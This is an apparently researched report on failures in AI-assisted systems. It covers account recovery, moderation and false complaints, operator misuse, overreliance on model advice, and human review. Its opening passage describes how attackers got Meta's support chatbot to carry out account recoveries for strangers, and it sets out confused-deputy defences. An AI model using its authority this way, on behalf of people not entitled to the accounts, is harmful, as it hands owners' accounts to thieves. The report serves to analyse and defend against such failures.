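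Meta told Maine's attorney general in a filing that 20,225 accounts were affected. SecurityWeek points out that this is an upper limit, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. The filing dates the incident to 17 April, and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, so the attackers took at most about 460 accounts a day on average. Their targets included the Obama White House account and short usernames that thieves can resell.

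Some details remain in dispute. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports researchers' claims that two-factor authentication did not stop the attack, which contradicts Meta's letter. Meta also says it disabled the tool the day it identified the attacks, but in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, users report losing accounts after the company had declared the issue resolved.

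The attackers could ask the chatbot directly for what they wanted, so they did not need indirect prompt injection. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot that could skip through the whole recovery process. A more capable model might have flagged some requests as suspicious, but it would still have had no reliable way to distinguish an account's owner from a stranger who knew the username.

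An assistant may have power over every account, while the person talking to it has a right to only one. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who isn't entitled to it. The remedy is to allow only the actions that the person has proved they may take, and to enforce that limit in ordinary software outside the model. For example, the assistant could start an account recovery, but other software would send the recovery link only to an address already on file.

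That rule would shut out owners who have also lost access to the old email address, who are among those who most need help. They need another route, such as an identity check by a person or a delay of several days during which the company sends warnings to the old address. Either would slow down recovery, which the assistant was meant to speed up.

Human help-desk staff can fall for the same request, but each person handles only a few cases an hour and may notice when several callers tell the same story. An assistant can repeat one mistake thousands of times.

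### False reports that trigger penalties

Outsiders can also use false complaints to get a platform to penalize somebody else. Platforms let users report posts and let copyright owners demand removals, and an account that receives enough complaints may lose its page.

*I terminated this channel*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes how Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe, lost its Instagram page after copyright claims. One claim concerned a post about a presidential decree on parliamentary elections. Reporters traced the supposed copyright owner to a gamer in Pakistan. The station recovered its page only after filing its own complaints.

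Fake copyright claims against news outlets are cheap to make. In Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli explains that an attacker can set up a website and backdate it so that a copied article appears to be the original. The journalists then have to prove that they wrote the article.

Attackers have also used fake accounts. *Serbia* (2026), by the European press-freedom centre ECPMF, reports at least 12 coordinated bot attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent Serbian media between 8 and 30 January 2026. Telegrafi's *Shqipëri* summarises a joint statement by press-freedom groups, who say bot activity and malicious reports contributed to account suspensions in Serbia. The groups also describe thousands of suspected fake followers suddenly appearing on accounts in Albania. A platform's spam defences could wrongly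 flag such a surge as the owner buying followers.

Dozens of Albanian accounts belonging to media outlets, activists and people documenting protests disappeared or lost functions around the start of September 2026. According to NUNS's *SafeJournalists*, Meta admitted on 4 September that it had removed some of them incorrectly but did not disclose how many or why. Activists blamed the government. CEETV reports a claim that somebody had paid a complainant in cryptocurrency to target several accounts, but found no publicly verified evidence of government involvement. The press-freedom groups say the accounts may not all have disappeared for the same reason.

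Even a careful complaints system is vulnerable to false claims if penalties accumulate. Suppose a platform rejects 90% of false copyright claims and suspends an account after upholding three. An attacker who files 40 false claims has about a 78% chance of getting the account suspended, if the platform judges each claim independently. Treating a burst of claims against one account as a single event would help more than judging each claim modestly better.

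None of these reports shows that a language model handled the complaints. A model could help a platform by flagging implausible claims, such as a gamer's claim to own a presidential decree. It could also help an attacker write hundreds of plausible complaints that do not resemble each other.

### When the operator changes the target

An operator can misuse a system more thoroughly than an outsider because the operator controls its instructions. For example, a platform that uses a language model to flag posts that threaten public officials could make it flag dissent by changing "threaten" to "criticise" in the instructions.

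To train a classifier for this, the operator would have to hire people to label examples, and some of them might refuse or tell a journalist. Rewriting a sentence in a language model's instructions takes one person a minute. The new instruction also applies immediately in every language the model can read, although the model may be much less accurate in some.

Language models probably change censorship most for organisations with less money, such as a small ministry, an employer or a university. Governments censored the internet with keyword lists and human staff before language models existed, and wealthy states could already afford to train classifiers. Language models also make censorship more adaptable, since an operator can start censoring a new nickname for a president on the day that protesters invent it.

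*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, warns that governments could use moderation models to watch or silence opposition groups, either directly or by pressuring platforms to do it. It also warns that the models can infer sensitive facts that users never disclosed. Both warnings are about what the technology makes possible, and the report's summary does not document a government doing either with a language model.

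There is more evidence that operators change how strictly a system treats particular groups. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now said that Meta had lowered its confidence threshold for Arabic content from 85% to 25% during crises. If the scores were true probabilities, this would mean that Meta went from treating a wrongful removal as nearly six times as bad as leaving up a violating post to treating it as a third as bad. Fatafta also said that Meta had a classifier for Arabic hate speech but none for Hebrew.

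Fatafta calls the result mass censorship, but attributes the change to a wish to catch as much harmful content as possible, which is a different aim from silencing Arabic speakers. The case concerns conventional classifiers, where an investigator can compare a number before and after the change. An operator can make the same change to a language model by rewriting its instructions, without changing any number. Outsiders would then need the old and new instructions and a set of posts on which to test both.

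Operators can also use an accurate system for a purpose that nobody tested. Suppose an immigration office obtains the flags from the moderation model described earlier, which had a precision of 32%, and refuses a visa to everyone the model flagged. The platform might have accepted that precision because it sent flagged posts to a reviewer. The immigration office would refuse roughly two applicants who hadn't broken the platform's rules for every one who had, and breaking those rules may itself be a poor reason to refuse a visa.

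Something similar has happened with translation. Fatafta described a Palestinian construction worker whom the authorities wrongly detained after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic post. The case predates today's language models. Facebook offered the translations so that users could read each other's posts, and an error rate acceptable for that purpose is far too high for deciding whom to arrest.

Some government pressure leaves a public record. Meta publishes the number of requests it receives from EU member states to act on content, broken down by country and alleged violation. These figures help track formal requests, but they may leave out pressure that an official applies in a private conversation with an executive.

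Companies that supply models can forbid censorship and surveillance in their terms of use, and Wisniak urges them to adopt terms based on human rights. A supplier that hosts its model can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. It has much less control over a model the customer has downloaded.

### What the counts of restricted accounts can establish

Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship, recorded 81 account removals and severe restrictions in 2024 and 210 in 2025. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the removals and restrictions affected movements focused on gender, health and justice, including abortion advice services and queer groups, so the figures do not cover political accounts in general. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that the organisation had recorded 657 takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first six months of the year,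 or about 110 a month, compared with fewer than 18 a month in 2025.

Meta told the Guardian that everyone is subject to the same rules and that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Recorded cases could rise sixfold without any change in Meta's behaviour. Suppose the company wrongly restricts 2,000 such accounts every six months. If Repro Uncensored hears about 5% of them in one period and 33% in a later one, its count rises from 100 to 660. The organisation uses its website to invite reports of censorship, and it helps some of those affected, so more people may contact it as it becomes better known. The 210 figure was also public before 2025 ended, so it may leave out some of that year's cases.

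But a real increase is also plausible, because Meta began expanding its use of AI moderation in March 2026. The counts fit either explanation, and they do not show how many restrictions were correct under Meta's rules or how many similar accounts the company left alone.

Even a complete count would not show whether anyone intended the restrictions, as a dispute over Brazil's presidential election illustrates. According to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October 2026 that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. In one example, Meta's automatic translation had changed a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" to "future president". The Portuguese words for "prisoner" and "president" look alike, so the mistake could easily have happened without any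 political motive, though it still helped Bolsonaro.

Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. But the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had been treated unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined the company's explanation.

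The prosecutor's point is good evidence of unequal treatment but much weaker evidence of intent. Technical errors can fall mostly on one side, since one candidate's supporters might report their opponents more often or use slang that a model misreads. The effect on the reach of Lula's campaign is the same whatever the cause, so a court has reason to demand equal treatment without proof of motive. The court did this on 15 October, threatening a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day.

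Meta's explanations can also be hard to check. On 17 October it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first said that the account had been far more active than normal. The next day he said that security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly suspended the account. The second explanation may reflect a more careful investigation, but outsiders could not test either one. If the second is correct, the suspension came from security software rather than from a language model judging political speech.

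Records showing who changed a rule, threshold or prompt, when, and for what stated reason would be better evidence of intent. Meta could separate error from better counting by publishing how often it restricts comparable accounts and how often it later reverses those decisions.

### A few suppliers behind many platforms

An operator may also apply somebody else's choices without realising it. Most platforms cannot afford to build a large language model, so they adapt models from a handful of companies. Wisniak worries that this will lead to what Wisniak calls "algorithmic monoculture", in which a decision made while training a model spreads to every platform that uses it. For example, if a model has learned to associate posts about Palestine with terrorism, each platform will inherit that association unless the platform corrects it.

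Using the same model across platforms can do harm even if it does not increase the number of errors. Suppose ten platforms each wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts about a protest. If their errors are independent, almost no post is removed from all ten, and someone whose post is removed from one platform can publish it on another. If all ten use the same model with the same instructions, they all remove the same 5% of posts.

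The argument for shared models is that they give smaller platforms tools they could never have built. A forum with three volunteer moderators can't realistically train its own model, so its alternatives are a keyword filter, a hosted classifier or very little moderation. Concentration also predates language models, since every site that used Google's Perspective had to accept Google's definition of toxicity. With policy-as-prompt, two platforms can give the same model different rules.

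This reply is persuasive about access but only partly resolves the worry about uniformity, because Barreto and colleagues found that written rules do not fully override a model's built-in tendencies. However, Fasching and Lelkes found that systems from different companies often gave different results for identical sentences. Online speech is therefore not yet subject to a single standard, but a platform's choice of supplier can determine which posts are removed.

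Wisniak recommends that platforms use several models and keep enough human moderators to cope if a model fails. Small models built for moderation, such as CoPE, could make this cheaper, as could shared projects such as ROOST, which develops open safety tools. Somebody still has to compare the models' decisions and settle disagreements, which is much easier for a large company than for a small group of volunteers.

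## Overreliance by the people who use the output

Many of the safeguards described so far end with a person checking the model's output, which helps only if that person notices the errors. Overreliance means accepting an incorrect output when the person could have discovered the error.

Suppose a language model dismisses a login from Lisbon as a business trip, a security analyst agrees, and the login turns out to be an intruder's. The analyst relied too much on the model if the company's travel records list no trip and the analyst could have checked them in a minute. If no available record could have exposed the intruder, the analyst could not have done better.

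### Overreliance and related problems

Accepting a model's answers without checking each one can be justified. If 999 in 1,000 dismissed alerts are harmless and checking one takes half an hour, a team would spend 500 hours for each wrong dismissal it found, so it may be sensible to check only a sample. A team that does this will occasionally miss an intruder that a full check would have caught, so accepting one wrong answer does not show that the team trusts the model too much overall.

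Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even over contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Suppose a model attributes activity in a security log to an employee's travel. An analyst with automation bias checks the travel records, finds no trip and still accepts the model's explanation. A complacent analyst has stopped checking the records at all. An analyst who has lost the skill of interpreting logs may open them but can't tell what they show. A reminder to check may help with complacency, but it can't restore a lost skill.

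The evidence for loss of skill is the weakest. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared that SOCs would produce a generation unable to work without language models. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes similar warnings about trainee doctors to viewpoint articles and surveys. The worry is plausible, but hour-long experiments cannot detect a decline in skill over several years.

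### How experiments measure overreliance

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of overreliance. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly by themselves and a model gets 90% right. Doctors who copied every answer would improve by 20 percentage points without catching any of the model's errors.

To measure overreliance, researchers need cases in which the advice is wrong, and some way of knowing what people would have decided without it. One method is to ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who made 736 decisions. After answering a question alone, each physician saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts, and could then revise their answer. Accuracy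 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed, and one of them was right, show how the physicians used the advice:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |

The first row measures how often physicians adopted good advice, and the second measures how often they resisted bad advice. In 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their correct answer. Accuracy still improved overall, so the overall figure does not show these losses.

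The other method is to assign people at random to see the advice or work without it, then compare their decisions on the same cases. Bono did this in the Microsoft phishing trial described earlier.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a model misses 10% of attacks, and an analyst who would miss 20% alone re-examines every alert that the model clears. If their errors are independent, the model and analyst together miss only 2%, as with the two malware detectors in the earlier example. But if the analyst accepts 80% of the model's wrong clearances, together they miss 8%, and the analyst catches only a fifth of the attacks that the model missed.

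The share of attacks missed is m × a, where m is the share the model wrongly clears and a is the share of those clearances the analyst accepts. Realistic values for a are the miss rates from Bono's trial, which were 46% when the agent gave a wrong verdict and 17% without the agent.

| Share of wrong clearances that the analyst accepts | Attacks missed if the model misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% (no real check) | 10% |
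| 80% | 8% |
| 46% (Bono's analysts who saw the verdict) | 4.6% |
| 20% (independent check in the example) | 2% |
| 17% (Bono's analysts without the agent) | 1.7% |

A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove overreliance, because an attack that fools the model may also fool an analyst who has never seen its verdict. In Bono's study, the comparison group's 17% reflects how hard the emails were, and the other 29 percentage points come from seeing the agent's verdict. However, the errors were planted, and emails that a model misses on its own are probably harder for people too, so both figures could be higher in practice.

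A better model can also make people check less. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from language models, warns that high accuracy can increase the risk that errors go unnoticed. If one in 1,000 clearances is wrong, an analyst who checks 50 a day encounters an error about once every 20 working days. If the model becomes ten times more accurate, the analyst encounters one every 200 working days and has little reason to stay alert. If a new model produces half as many wrong clearances but analysts accept 80% of them instead of 40%, the team misses as many attacks as before.

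### What security practitioners fear

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners for an average of 79 minutes each: seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. Participants sketched a workflow that used a language model, argued against their own design, and rated five risks that the researchers had chosen: invented facts, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and overreliance. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews.

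The main reason was the fear of missing an attack. Earlier research on SOCs had found that false alarms were the main burden, but these practitioners worried more that a trusted model would dismiss something real. One security chief described the change as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". Most of the participants who discussed the causes blamed human factors rather than the technology, and the researchers grouped these into seven:

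| Factor | How it leads to overreliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Junior analysts trust suggestions more than senior ones do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | Growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut under a heavy workload |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired analysts have less energy for critical evaluation |
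| Presentation | A wrong explanation can still be coherent |
| Shared responsibility | Analysts feel less accountable when the model takes part in the decision |

A security operations center manager described how overreliance could develop gradually. People find that the model works, skip a review because that is easier, and then skip it again, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone having noticed. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify the model's output.

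Many of the technical safeguards that participants wanted were missing from their own SOCs. In almost every interview, somebody suggested having the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers, but only one participant reported doing so. Others wanted to train models on their own data but lacked the data, money or expertise. Using a second model to check the first was also mostly a proposal. Participants did have experienced colleagues to review the work, but overreliance weakens that safeguard.

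The interviews record only participants' perceptions. Participants may have overstated how carefully they check, and the researchers' list of risks may have made them think more about overreliance. The ratings are good evidence of what worries practitioners, but they do not show how often analysts accept a wrong verdict.

Models can dismiss many real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90% of false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where it was given evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the software had detected disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue. Other designs do far better, including the AIDA system described earlier, so a team needs to know its own system's miss rate to judge how dangerous it is for analysts to trust it.

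### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the others could consult versions with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult the model.

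*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

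However, every physician in the trial had access to AI, so part of the difference may be the benefit of good advice that the second group did not receive, rather than harm from bad advice. Bono's trial is better evidence of overreliance in the strict sense, because his comparison group judged the same emails without any advice.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how trust changes with repeated use. In the first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. A second experiment left out this feedback.

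Across all four experiments, people who received feedback trusted a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. People evidently could not tell from the conversation alone which model to trust.

Like the people without feedback, analysts who wrongly close an alert often never learn that they missed an intruder. But the experiments only partly support what the practitioners believed. Trust in the model tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, instead of growing with familiarity. Five conversations may be too few to reveal habits that form over months.

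Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes that physicians wrote with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, though it does not show that they would have noticed a wrong one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials use written cases instead of live consultations. A doctor in a clinic can question the patient, but may also have less time to check the model's output.

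### When people reject good advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them, so encouraging them to rely less on a model can increase their errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, and the rest 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access therefore missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

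Chanda and colleagues' figures also support this objection. Physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 cases when CORA was wrong, but did not adopt its correct answer in 61 cases when they had been wrong. In that study, rejecting good advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice.

The same trade-off appears in Bono's trial. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict correctly agreed that a harmless email was harmless 86% of the time, compared with 65% for those without it. Suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails, 50 of them malicious:

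| | False alarms | Missed malicious emails | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts see the verdict | 133 | 23 | 156 |
| Analysts do not see it | 333 | 9 | 341 |

Showing the verdict prevents about 200 false alarms and causes about 14 extra misses. By the earlier threshold rule, hiding the verdict is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. That is clearly true for some attacks, but a team that looked only at the wrong verdicts that people accepted would overlook the false alarms that showing the verdict prevents.

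Giving a person the final decision can make the combined system worse than the model alone. The calculation of the second check assumed that the analyst reviewed only what the model had cleared, and that everything the model flagged went forward. But Bono's analysts rejected 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. If they decided every case for a model that catches 90% of malicious emails, they would miss about 15% of those emails, while the model alone would miss 10%. Their misses would include about 11% that the model had caught and 5% that it had not (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding).

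A remedy that only makes people more suspicious of a model's advice leads them to reject more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. A better remedy helps them tell right advice from wrong.

### Explanations and citations

Many practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wanted models to show their reasoning and sources, but others pointed out that sound reasoning can accompany a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and mathematics problems that participants could seldom solve themselves. Five groups of 25 people judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported accuracy and how often participants accepted right answers.

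| Shown with the answer | Accuracy of judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 56% | 65% | 52% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 58% | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning text | 60% | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 60% | 68% | 47% |

The researchers conclude that only arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests, because people who read the full reasoning were just as accurate, though they made different kinds of errors. They accepted more answers, both right and wrong, while people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong ones. With about 200 judgements per group, chance could explain much of the variation.

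A larger experiment found a clearer benefit from presenting both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 ordinary users in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help.

When the AI was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct law, compared with 74% of those who saw both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. At these rates, showing both sides gives better results overall unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Seeing both sides also took people about half a minute longer when the AI was right. The most harmful errors were suggestions of a closely related law, which a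 busy moderator would also find hardest to notice.

Explanations can help specialists who know enough to judge them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice, while a list of five possible diagnoses made little difference. When both the model's leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 80% of the time if it came in a list, but 30% if it came with step-by-step reasoning.

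Part of that benefit came from better advice. The model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, while the first item in its lists was right in 65%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy, but it was not significant when they compared only cases in which the three kinds of advice were all right or all wrong.

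Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study relied more on CORA's answers when they thought the cited sources supported those answers. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. They adopted CORA's right answers 77% of the time when they perceived support and 34% when they did not. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so part of the link may exist because physicians who already found an answer convincing judged its sources more generously.

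There is less evidence from working security operations centers. Hahn and colleagues cite a study in which analysts made little use of an explanation tool and became no more accurate with it.

### Confidence displays

A model's wording can convey confidence even when it gives no confidence score. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) estimates the resulting risk by multiplying how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often such answers are wrong. In English, people relied on them 66% of the time and GPT-4o's were wrong 11% of the time, giving a risk of 7.5%. In Japanese, the rates were 79% and 15%, giving a risk of 11.7%.

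GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Wording that makes English-speaking analysts cautious may therefore not work for speakers of other languages. The study used difficult trivia questions, and participants saw only the opening words of an answer before deciding whether to rely on it or look it up. Relying on a source that is right 89% of the time may be reasonable for trivia, so some of the reliance that the study counted as risky is justified.

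In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty, whereas the type of explanation made no difference to their confidence. Displaying certainty is useful only if the model's certainty is well calibrated.

The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9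 points.

The rating was an average of scores from three other language models, so it was closer to a second opinion than to ChatGPT's own confidence. That may be why it helped, since a model that is confident in its own error will rate it highly. But errors written by researchers may be easier for other models to detect than the errors models make themselves. If all the models share a mistake, they will rate it highly and the light will be green.

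### Deciding first, training and planted errors

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is meant to preserve their independent judgement. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant. These overall scores do not show whether deciding first helped clinicians resist wrong advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians decided first, but they still gave up 35% of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

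Deciding first leaves a record of how often people change a right answer to a wrong one. For the check to be independent, the first decision must also affect what happens next. For example, if an analyst marks an alert as suspicious before seeing that the model cleared it, the system could require a second analyst to review the alert before anyone closes it. This restores most of the benefit calculated earlier, but the team loses the time it would have saved by letting the model's verdict guide its reading.

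Training alone is not enough, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of it and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm. Professional experience seems to help but does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product, which was not a language model. Inexperienced readers were correct 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

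To counter complacency, a team can plant test cases in the queue where the model's verdict is known to be wrong, then promptly tell analysts which ones they missed. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal for such "reliance drills". There is little direct evidence that the drills reduce overreliance, but Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust the bad model only when they received feedback, which is a good reason to try them.

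Drills would also measure the acceptance rate needed for the double-check calculation. If analysts accept 23 of 50 planted clearances, the measured rate is 46%, and the true rate is probably between 32% and 60%. To find out how much of this acceptance is due to overreliance, the team could give the same cases to other analysts without the verdict.

The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, or the drill will only teach analysts to spot obvious fakes. Analysts who expect planted errors may also start rejecting good advice, so the team should also score how they handle the model's correct verdicts. The team also needs to make sure nobody dismisses a real attack as another test.

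## Human review and appeals as a way of correcting errors

A reviewer who never defers to a model can still fail to correct its errors. For example, a moderator may see at once that "I'll kill you if you're late again" is a joke, but the post stays down if the software gives moderators no way to restore it. The fault lies in how the platform set up the review rather than in how the moderator weighed the model's output, as it would with automation bias, so more training for the moderator would not help.

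### When review can correct an error

A review can correct an error only if the reviewer has enough time to examine the case, enough evidence to see what the model got wrong, and the authority to reverse the decision. The reversal must then take effect. The review must come before the harm, or the organisation must be able to undo the harm. Unless somebody checks every case, the person affected must be able to start the review.

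One unmet condition is enough to make human review or an appeal useless. A security analyst may have an hour to review a case and full authority to act, but see only the model's summary, which leaves out a crucial login. A platform may restore a wrongly removed post announcing a demonstration, but only two days after the event. A bank may readily correct unfair refusals when customers complain, but few will complain if it never tells them that a model assessed their application.

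An organisation can limit the harm done while a case waits for human review by taking a mild step first, such as pausing an account's uploads instead of closing the account. The pause becomes more harmful as the review queue gets longer. For somebody who sells things through the account, an hour's pause is a nuisance, but two weeks is close to a ban.

Appeals mostly correct false positives, because a person who loses an account knows about it and wants it back. They correct few false negatives, although someone who reported a threat may complain if the platform leaves it up.

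Risk scores are hard to correct through appeals. A prisoner can show that his file records a fight he was not in, and the prison can correct the file and recalculate his score. But he cannot prove that a 30% risk of reoffending was wrong, because whether or not he reoffends, the outcome would be consistent with a 30% risk. Reviewing one case can therefore correct the facts behind a score, but detecting miscalibration requires comparing many people's scores with what they went on to do.

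### How many cases people can review

Suppose a platform's model flags 10,000 posts a day and a person spends three minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts without breaks or meetings. If each reviewer works five days a week, the platform would need about 88 of them to cover all seven days, before allowing for holidays and illness.

If only 21 reviewers are at work each day, they can either spend about one minute on each post or keep to three minutes, reviewing 3,360 posts a day and leaving 6,640 waiting. After five days the backlog would be 33,200 posts, which would take the same team almost ten days to clear even if the model flagged nothing new. The platform could truthfully say in both cases that people review flagged posts, so that statement doesn't show whether reviews are rushed or delayed.

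Many platforms save time by acting first and reviewing only the cases that users appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are wrong, roughly the error rate that Meta reports. If 30% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 750 appeals. At ten minutes each, these take 125 hours, or about 16 shifts. If reviewers recognise 80% of the wrongful removals they see, they restore 240 posts, and the other 760 wrongly removed posts stay down.

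The platform could not learn its true error rate, 10%, from its appeal statistics. Users would win 32% of appeals, and the platform would reverse 2.4% of its removals. To measure the error rate, the platform would have to review a random sample of all its removals, including those that nobody appealed.

### The wrongful bans at Discord

Between May and early July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts for posting harmless images. Users noticed that pictures containing grids, such as chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft, led to bans. One user claimed that Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

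GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) gives the company's explanation in full. Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags similar ones. Because this produces false matches, a member of the Trust and Safety team reviews what the software flags. During the review, the software is supposed to pause the account's uploads, but a bug made it ban the account instead. Staff cleared the accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place.

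If this explanation is right, reviewers correctly cleared accounts thousands of times but the accounts stayed locked, and more careful review would not have unlocked them. Discord could have found the bug early by counting the accounts that were still locked after staff had cleared them, a number that should always be close to zero.

The system Discord described uses similarity matching, not a language model. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) points to perceptual hashing, a common method. It typically turns an image grey, shrinks it and records how bright each small square is compared with its neighbours, which gives similar images similar codes. A chessboard has a very plain pattern of light and dark, so its code could plausibly resemble that of some other image, but Discord did not explain in its statement why grids matched. Dellinger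 notes that the company seemed to avoid the word "AI", although it has elsewhere described using machine learning to find child abuse material.

According to the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, the flags bypassed human review. Discord says that people did review the flags, but the ban remained afterwards. Discord needs to make sure that a person sees each case if the OECD entry is right, or that reviewers' decisions are applied to the accounts if its own version is right.

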